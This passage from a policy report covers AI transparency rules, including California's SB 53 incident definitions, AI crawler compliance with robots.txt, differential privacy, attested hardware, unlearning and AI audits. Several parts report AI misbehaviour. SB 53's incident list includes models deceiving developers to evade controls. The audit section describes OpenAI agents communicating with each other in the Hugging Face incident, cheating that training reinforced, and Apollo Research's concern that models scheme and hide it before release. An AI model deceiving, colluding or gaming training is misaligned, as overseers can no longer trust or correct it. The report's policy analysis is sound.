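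The federal government may still override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and the White House has asked Congress to replace them with a light-touch national law.

Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce any cases. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards that it had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make this complaint only because the framework was public, but the case suggests that a developer can protect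 itself by writing a vague framework.

### How one definition can empty a duty

Developers can describe only the failures they know about, so governments also want reports of what goes wrong after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned after his veto, recommended compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Incident reports can alert a regulator to harms that nobody had thought of, but the number that arrive depends largely on what counts as an incident.

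The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident". The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, if an AI system directly or indirectly causes them. Critics of the Commission's draft guidance complained that it assumes a single system is at fault. If a hospital's booking agent and an insurer's agent both work as designed but together keep cancelling a patient's operation, each developer could conclude that its own system had not caused the harm, and nobody would report it.

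The definition also leaves out near misses, from which aviation authorities learn a great deal. If PlainLetter gives a fatal dose and a nurse notices in time, the Act does not require a report. The reporting duty will presumably produce few reports before the delayed rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

California has already seen a similar problem in practice. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts only these events:

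- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, requires developers to report the theft of weights within five days.

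*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model was involved in a 2026 hack that the law, SB 53, did not cover. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation anyway, and on 29 September his office subpoenaed OpenAI over what it calls the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). California can still investigate under its other powers, but a reporting duty should give officials the basic facts without a subpoena.

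The narrow definition was at least partly deliberate. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to start with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields had overwhelmed officials with trivial reports. They also wanted the state to widen the criteria as it learned more. SB 53 requires a yearly review only of the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, so the legislature would have to notice the problem with the definition of incidents on its own.

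The same definition weakens whistleblower protection, because the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a danger may not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group that the law protects.

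Even a good definition would not get every incident reported. Compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines, for example, has been low. The public may not learn much from the incident reports California receives, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and requires only a yearly summary with names removed, starting in 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

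### From publication to a change in behaviour

Publishing a fact about a model improves the model only if someone reads it and responds in a way the developer cares about. This could easily happen with PlainLetter. The hospital might read that 2.5% of its hardest letters will contain a wrong dose and refuse to buy until the figure falls. The company has few other customers, so it would retrain the model.

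With a frontier model, the process can fail at the start because readers need different information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) includes a survey in which members of a product team rank about ten kinds of information, from citations for a chatbot's answers to the data used to build the model. A safety framework written for regulators is unlikely to help someone who wants to know whether to trust an answer. Even experts struggle to compare two models if the developers used different tests or didn't explain how they ran them.

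Many of the people at risk also can't act on the disclosures. A patient using the hospital's website can't choose another model, and the victim of a hack may never have been a customer of the company whose model carried it out. That leaves regulators, journalists and large buyers to act for them.

Developers also have little reason to publish bad results, and the scores in the 2025 index are consistent with this. The index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

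Restaurant hygiene grades provide some evidence on how well disclosure works when nearly everyone reads it. In 1998 Los Angeles County started requiring restaurants to display their grades in their windows. An influential study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose and that fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the fall in illness to the end of a salmonella outbreak. It is still unclear whether the grades reduced illness, even though they were about as simple and visible as a disclosure can be.

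### Trade secrets and "transparency washing"

Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets, especially about data and training methods. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that a company can share more sensitive information with the government alone. They also argue that the industry's disclosure practices are still so immature that developers could disclose much more without sacrificing anything important. General information about a model's risks rarely helps an attacker, and developers can withhold the details of a particular flaw until the people affected have had time to fix it.

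This reply seems right for much of what the index covers, such as how a company enforces its rules for users. IBM disclosed almost everything and stayed in business. But IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, so it probably had less to hide than OpenAI or Google. The reply is also weaker for training data, because a list of good sources could save a rival a lot of work.

SB 53 lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides what is necessary, and readers of the redacted version can't tell whether the redactions were justified. An auditor or official would have to check the original.

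Other critics think disclosure does too little. They use the term "transparency washing" for publishing information instead of making real changes. This criticism could apply to the state laws. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law may have changed less for them than its supporters claim.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability or remedy harm. They argue that information should be public, so that journalists, researchers and campaigners can use it as well as officials, and that governments should plan in advance how to analyse it and act on it. The Midas Project's complaint is a small example of people outside government using public information. Government planning is still mostly missing in California, where incident reports are confidential and the law does not tie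 specific findings to specific responses.

A better defence of these laws may be that they make it harder for companies to become less transparent. Meta and AI21 Labs could stop disclosing information in 2025 because nothing obliged them to continue. Under SB 53, a large developer can rewrite its safety framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly supports compulsory transparency as a "starting point", because it holds developers to their commitments without fixing detailed rules for a fast-changing technology. Singer and colleagues also see SB 53 as a first step, and want the evidence it produces to shape stronger laws later.

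## Standards for data privacy

A regulator's licensing tests for PlainLetter would probably look for wrong doses, and a registry entry would give the number of patients' letters used to train it and the hospitals they came from. Neither would show whether the patients had agreed to this use, or whether someone could extract their names and diagnoses from the model. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating a lot of text with it and picking out the parts that looked memorised. Some passages contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

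Greater openness could make this worse. If the company published all 180,000 letters, anyone could check its claims but also read about the patients. A similar problem arose when The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over copyright, asked for users' conversations as evidence. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although the users were not parties to the case.

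Anyone who wants open standards to do the work of licences therefore needs standards for personal data too.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

A data-use signal is a machine-readable statement by a person or website of how others may use their data. The oldest one still in wide use is robots.txt, a text file that websites have offered since 1994 to crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically. A hospital's file might look like this:

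```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /patients/
Allow: /patients/leaflets/
```

A crawler that follows the standard, which the IETF published in 2022, downloads this file first and looks for the group of lines with its own name. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, finds the first group and stays off the whole site. Crawlers that the file does not name use the second group and avoid the patient pages. If two rules fit the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so these crawlers are still allowed to download the leaflets.

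Under the standard, a site that refuses to show its robots.txt has set no restrictions. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026), a survey of 10,000 leading websites, first counted 715 such sites as blocking every crawler and reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot. The corrected figure is 16.8% of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt was readable. Only 6.7% blocked the crawler that feeds ChatGPT's search results, presumably because most sites want people to find them.

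Restrictions on AI crawlers grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an analysis of the web text in common training collections. In April 2023, almost none of this text was off limits to AI crawlers. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the text overall and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Robots.txt is poorly suited to keeping content out of training data. A site has to name each crawler it wants to block, so a new one gets in until somebody notices it. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports Google's own view that the file covers crawling and has no bearing on how anyone uses the content afterwards. A site can therefore use it to allow search indexing but refuse training only if the company has separate crawlers for the two.

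### Signals about purpose

Since early 2025, the IETF's working group on AI preferences has been working on a standard way to state which uses of online content are allowed. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines a set of uses that a site can allow or disallow. A site that allows search but disallows training would write `train-ai=n, search=y`. Software that reads the line treats each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If a photographer's image file disallows training and the website hosting it allows training, then training is disallowed, although a contract can override both preferences.

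In the August 2026 draft, "training" covers only models that generate synthetic content, so a refusal of training would not apply to a company that scraped faces to build a recognition system.

The group has struggled to agree on uses that fall between training and search, such as a chatbot that looks up a page and answers from it. It temporarily removed the disputed terms from the draft. By the end of October, the current draft distinguished training, AI answers and search, according to AI観測ラボ's *検索には載せたい。でもAI学習には使わないで。IETFの「aipref」とは？* (2026). The group had already moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, and it missed the later deadline as well.

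On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour a signal for opting out of AI training, designed by Anthropic engineer Kevin Kelley. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, where the crawler's name would go. Older crawlers should ignore the group, as they do any group addressed to another crawler. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives start dates of 1 February 2027 for Microsoft and early 2027 for Google, but none yet for the other two. At Google, the signal will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, so its effect will differ slightly between companies.

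Kelley's document has no formal standing at the IETF, but *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) argues that it may become the standard in practice because the companies behind it are so large. The Model Context Protocol spread in much the same way. Cooper also points out that the document offers no matching signal for search, even though Google and Microsoft control nearly all of the web search market.

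All these signals convey the preferences of website owners. A woman who describes her illness on a patients' forum has no control over the forum's robots.txt, and the forum's owner may be willing to sell her posts. The signals mostly benefit site owners and copyright holders, and give her some protection only if their interests match hers.

### Whether AI crawlers comply

The best controlled evidence comes from a Duke University study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). It tested four versions of robots.txt on one busy university site in early 2025, each for two weeks. One version barred most bots from everything except a single directory, and the last barred them from the whole site. The table shows the share of each bot's requests that followed the rules.

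| Bot | Operator | Promised to obey? | One directory open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

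OpenAI's low scores in the middle test are puzzling, since its bots obeyed the stricter file completely. They may have been slow to pick up the new rules. Apple's result may reflect its stated policy rather than a broken promise. Its documentation says that its crawler follows the instructions for Google's if a file names only Google's, and the Duke file gave Google's crawler free access.

Kim and colleagues also left out bots that made fewer than five requests under any version, so their results could miss a bot that read the ban and stayed away. They relied on the names that bots give themselves. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and often serve as anonymous scrapers, obeyed the full ban in only 1% of their requests.

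Commercial figures are further apart. TollBit, which helps publishers monitor bots and charge them for access, found that 3.3% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt at the end of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025 the share had reached 30%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which draws on more than 5,000 websites, reports that bots follow the rules 98.5% of the time.

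Much of the gap probably comes from what the two companies count. Known Agents counts all bots, including search engines', while TollBit counts AI bots on sites whose owners are unusually keen to keep them out. Each company also has a commercial interest in its own finding, since TollBit sells a paywall for bots and Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files.

TollBit's figures also include pages that chatbots fetch to answer a user's question. OpenAI tells site owners that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to these visits because a person started them. OpenAI removed its promise of compliance in December 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity and Google take the same view, while Anthropic says that all its bots obey robots.txt. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page-fetching agents that TollBit identified on European sites reached off-limits pages. This measure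 differs from the earlier ones, so it does not show that compliance improved.

The evidence suggests that the best-known American crawlers that collect AI training data mostly obey a clear ban. A site has much less protection against chatbots acting for a user, and very little against scrapers that hide their identity.

### What makes a signal binding

Keller and Thomson write that the preferences expressed with their vocabulary "are not a security mechanism." The law determines whether anyone has to follow such a signal, and in the United States robots.txt has little legal force on its own. In December 2025 a federal judge rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented a technical barrier by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt file. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

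EU copyright law gives these signals more weight. It allows commercial data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and a machine-readable refusal counts as a reservation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to following robots.txt. The strictest enforcement of this open standard comes from a licensing system. Under China's national standard for generative AI, a company could in principle fail its filing for ignoring robots.txt.

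Network companies can also enforce a site owner's wishes. In September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, began blocking training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with advertisements, for customers new to its network. A crawler can't ignore this block as it could a robots.txt file. But the block gives a private company control over access, and blocking can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites research by Rutgers and Wharton, which found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

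Global Privacy Control is an example of a privacy signal supported by statute. A browser with the setting on adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to every request it sends, and the website should then stop selling or sharing that visitor's personal data.

An earlier signal called Do Not Track worked in nearly the same way as Global Privacy Control, but no law required websites to act on it and most ignored it. California treats Global Privacy Control as a valid legal request. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado and Connecticut have similar rules, and in September 2025 the three states announced a joint investigation of companies' compliance. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

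The signal is still a limited tool against AI training. It should prevent a website from selling a visitor's browsing history to a model developer, but it generally doesn't prevent the website from training its own model on that history. It also can't recall data the site has already sold.

### Differential privacy

A model can leak its training data even when everyone whose data was used gave permission. Removing names helps less than people expect, because a rare disease, a date and a town may be enough to identify a patient. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds enough randomness to a result that nobody can tell much from it about whether any one person's data was included.

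Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a result, such as a count or a trained model, with some randomness along the way. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including one person's data can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. If ε and δ were both 0, the result would not depend on anyone's data and would be useless.

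Surveys on sensitive subjects used a version of this idea, called randomised response, decades earlier. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Everybody gives the true answer with probability 0.75 and the false one with probability 0.25. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has taken drugs as from someone who has not, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1, with δ equal to zero.

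Researchers can still estimate the share of people who have taken drugs. If that share is p, the expected share of yes answers is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. If 40% say yes, the estimate for p is 30%. A yes from a particular person raises the probability that they have taken drugs from 30% to about 56%, which is still far from certain.

The coin tosses make the survey less accurate. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 if everyone had told the truth. The survey would need between four and five times as many people to reach the same accuracy. Privacy also weakens if the researchers ask the same people again with fresh coin tosses: ε doubles, and a drug user is nine times as likely as a non-user to answer yes both times.

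For a language model, the developer usually adds the noise during training. The training program works out how each example would change the model's weights, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, adds the changes together and then adds random noise to the sum. It also keeps a running total of the privacy loss. No single example can have much influence on the model, which protects privacy but makes rare facts hard to learn.

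Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much capability a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy from the start. It has a billion parameters and an ε of 2. It correctly answered about 11% of the questions on a common trivia test, while a Google model of the same size without this protection answered about 40%. Google described VaultGemma as roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier, and found no sign that it had memorised its training text.

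The loss of accuracy can be much smaller when a developer starts from an existing model. Da Yu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a model fine-tuned privately, with an ε of 6.7, correctly classified whether one sentence followed from another in 87.8% of cases, compared with 90.2% without privacy. The five-person company's position is closer to this. It could train on its hospital letters privately and might lose only a little accuracy, though it would have to check whether the extra errors involved unusual doses. The privacy guarantee wouldn't cover people whose data was used to train OpenBase, the model the company started from.

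A claim of differential privacy can mislead even if it is true. In guidelines published in March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises people evaluating such claims to check the unit of privacy as well as ε. The unit is whose data, or how much of it, the guarantee protects. VaultGemma's unit is a stretch of 1,024 tokens, which is fewer than a thousand words. If details about one person appear in ten stretches, the bound for that person rises from e² (about 7) to e²⁰ (nearly 500 million), which guarantees practically nothing, though the real leak may be far smaller. PlainLetter's developers should use the patient as the unit rather than the letter, because some patients have many letters.

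The guidelines also cover faulty software, poor security around the raw data, and who sees that data before anyone adds noise. They do not set one acceptable value of ε, and the values used in practice vary widely. The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 data that states use to draw voting districts, nearly ten times Google's figure. A standard that requires only "differential privacy" would therefore allow almost any value of ε.

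### Private processing on attested hardware

Differential privacy protects people whose data was used to train a model, but not a patient who pastes a hospital letter into a chatbot, because the model has to process the letter to answer. The operator normally promises in a privacy policy not to keep or misuse the letter. Attested hardware lets the patient's device check part of that promise before sending the letter.

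Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some Apple Intelligence requests since 2024, works roughly as follows:

1. Apple records a fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not quietly edit.
2. When a server starts, a protected part of its chip measures the software and signs an attestation, a statement of which program is running. The attestation includes the server's encryption key.
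3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log.
4. If both are in order, it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Another company's relay passes the request on, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
5. The server answers and discards the request. Its software has no tools that would let Apple's staff log in and look around.

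Apple also publishes the software so that security researchers can examine it. If Apple wrote a special version to spy on one user, that user's phone would not communicate with it unless the version appeared in the log.

The user still has to trust Apple for a good deal. Apple designs the chip, certifies the servers, writes the software and runs the log. It has released source code for only some of the components, so researchers must work out the rest from the finished program. The attestation shows which program is running, and somebody still has to find out whether that program leaks data. (The same hardware could help to prove that a developer really ran a safety test, but that is a separate use.)

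The approach is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on the equivalent technology from Intel and AMD. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can make a server appear to be running software that it isn't. The researchers did not test Apple's chips, but WhatsApp's similar service, Private Processing, relies on AMD hardware.

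Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside what their products protect against, because the attacks require physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for users worried about a remote hacker, but less reassuring for those worried about the company that owns the data centre or a government that can enter it.

### Taking data to another provider

People who dislike how a company treats their data can try to leave. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they can ask the company for the data they have provided in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. They can also have it sent directly to another provider where this is technically feasible.

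The right to data portability has limited use for chatbots. A user can download years of conversations from ChatGPT, but no widely adopted standard specifies how another company's chatbot should read them. The right also doesn't cover what the provider has inferred about the user, which may be what makes the service feel personal. A common format would make it easier to switch providers, but it would also make a complete archive of someone's private questions easy to steal, so the standard would need to include strong identity checks for anyone requesting the data.

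Leaving a provider does not delete the user's data. The user has to request deletion separately, and a model trained on the conversations may already exist.

### Publishing facts about a training set without exposing people

A developer can safely say a good deal about its data. Nothing in PlainLetter's record identifies a patient, and the EU's required summaries of training data are similarly general. More detail can put privacy at risk, but researchers often have good reasons to ask for it. Someone checking whether the model works for people with HIV would want to know how many of the letters mention HIV.

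Suppose the company publishes exact counts with each release. Version 1.1 has 179,999 letters, of which 41 mention HIV, and version 1.2 has one more letter and a count of 42. Together, the two tables reveal the new patient's diagnosis to anyone who knows whose letter the company added, though neither would alone. Differential privacy handles this well by adding a little random noise to each count. With ε = 1, a count would typically be off by about one, which would hardly matter to the researcher but would leave the neighbour unsure of the diagnosis. The company would have to limit how many such tables it published, since each one weakens the privacy guarantee.

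A search tool that tells people whether their own data is in the set would be dangerous for a set of hospital discharge letters, because an employer could type in someone's name and learn from a "yes" that the person had been in hospital. To prevent this, the company would need to check each person's identity first, which means collecting more personal data.

Researchers can answer some questions only by reading the letters. They can't judge from statistics, for example, whether the software removed the names. The company could let an auditor read a sample under a duty of confidence and publish only the result. This keeps the patients' information confidential, but the public has to trust the auditor.

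### Deletion after training

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. If a patient invokes it, the company can delete her letter from its files in minutes. Removing the letter's effect from a model trained on it is harder, because training changed millions of weights by tiny amounts and the letter isn't stored in any single place.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store such data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious and said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of someone's data being extracted, or revealed in answer to ordinary questions,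 is insignificant. If the developer trained on the data unlawfully, an authority may order it to retrain or delete the model.

Retraining without the letter is the only complete remedy, but doing this for each request would be far too expensive for a frontier model. A developer can prepare for deletion requests by splitting the data. If the company trained twenty small models, each on a different twentieth of the letters, and combined their answers, it would only have to retrain one of them to delete a letter. But each model would learn from much less data, so the answers would probably get worse.

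An easier method is to filter the output. If the developer blocks the patient's name, the model stops mentioning her, but it also stops mentioning other people with the same name, and her data may still be in the weights. Filters also offer little protection with an open-weight model, because anyone running their own copy can remove them.

Machine unlearning, a small amount of extra training meant to make a model forget, often hides knowledge instead of removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in 2024 and found that the models kept about 21% of what they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the team compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory. A regulator who tested only the uncompressed model could easily conclude that the deletion had worked.

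Training with differential privacy makes it easier to deal with requests to remove a person's data from a model, because it limits how much one patient's letters can affect the model. Retraining without those letters would hardly change it. The company would still have to delete them from its files, which can conflict with outside checks. An auditor who wants to confirm next year that the model never trained on children's records will need the original letters, or at least a reliable account of what they contained.

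## Checking disclosures through audits and cryptographic records

A standard form doesn't stop a developer from entering false information. If the company entered 1 wrong dose instead of 16 in PlainLetter's record, the hospital's software would read the file without reporting an error.

In an audit, an outsider checks a company's disclosures against the evidence. The company can also use cryptography to make records that it can't change later without getting caught.

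### What auditors get to see

The hospital could check PlainLetter's error rate by paying a pharmacist to review a few hundred new letters. Frontier developers make claims that are much harder for outsiders to check, such as that their model weights are safe from theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than its ordinary users. The evaluators' contracts were usually confidential, and some developers did not name the evaluators they used.

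Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it should catch | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an online connection, with safety filters on or off; documents the company supplies; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
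| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All weights and training data; any system or decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
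| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but the auditor has mostly relied on the company's own account of how it built the model and what else it is building. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use.

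Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they wrote, only a few recent reviews had reached even the first level. The fourth level was not yet feasible. They envision it for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

A thorough audit can also leave out the most important question. In August 2026 three independent researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, published a review of the Hugging Face incident, over which California has subpoenaed OpenAI. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to work out how its AI agents had communicated with each other. But *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Outsiders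 have only OpenAI's account of that. Its own report, published the same day as the review, said that complex cheating had increased during one of the training runs behind the model and that training had then reinforced it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants auditors to examine versions of a model from partway through training. It argues that a model could start to scheme during training and learn to hide it before release, when most tests take place.

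### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron's collapse as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI evaluators are in an even weaker position, because they also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model.

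There is some good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

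Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as a levy on the industry or payment by insurers, but don't recommend a particular one. Miles Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that takes no money from frontier developers, though several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free.

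Finding independent experts is also difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Many experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from owning such shares and having an outside body accredit auditors and inspect their work.

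The Illinois law, whose audits start in 2028, settles some of these questions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give its auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own safety framework. Vague frameworks could therefore be as much of a problem as in California. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was removed from the final law during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

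Few people will see the full Illinois reports. A developer must publish a summary and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to read the unredacted report.

### New York City's law on hiring software

The main real-world test of compulsory AI audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It covers employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race, and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates about the tool. No official has to approve the tool, and the law sets no pass mark for the audit.

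The audits report an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate, 0.4, divided by the men's, 0.5, which gives 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

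For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this definition, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but avoided using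 them for New York jobs.

Employers also had a good reason to keep bad results private. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in posted audits were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fall short of that figure.

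Gerchick and colleagues later tried to collect every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced their old audit with a new one at the same web address.

Many of the audits also left out applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know. Suppose another 50 people apply in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool advances 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 50 out of 150, or 0.33, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

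*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law also doesn't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, or whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass these audits and still discriminate by race, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

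In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

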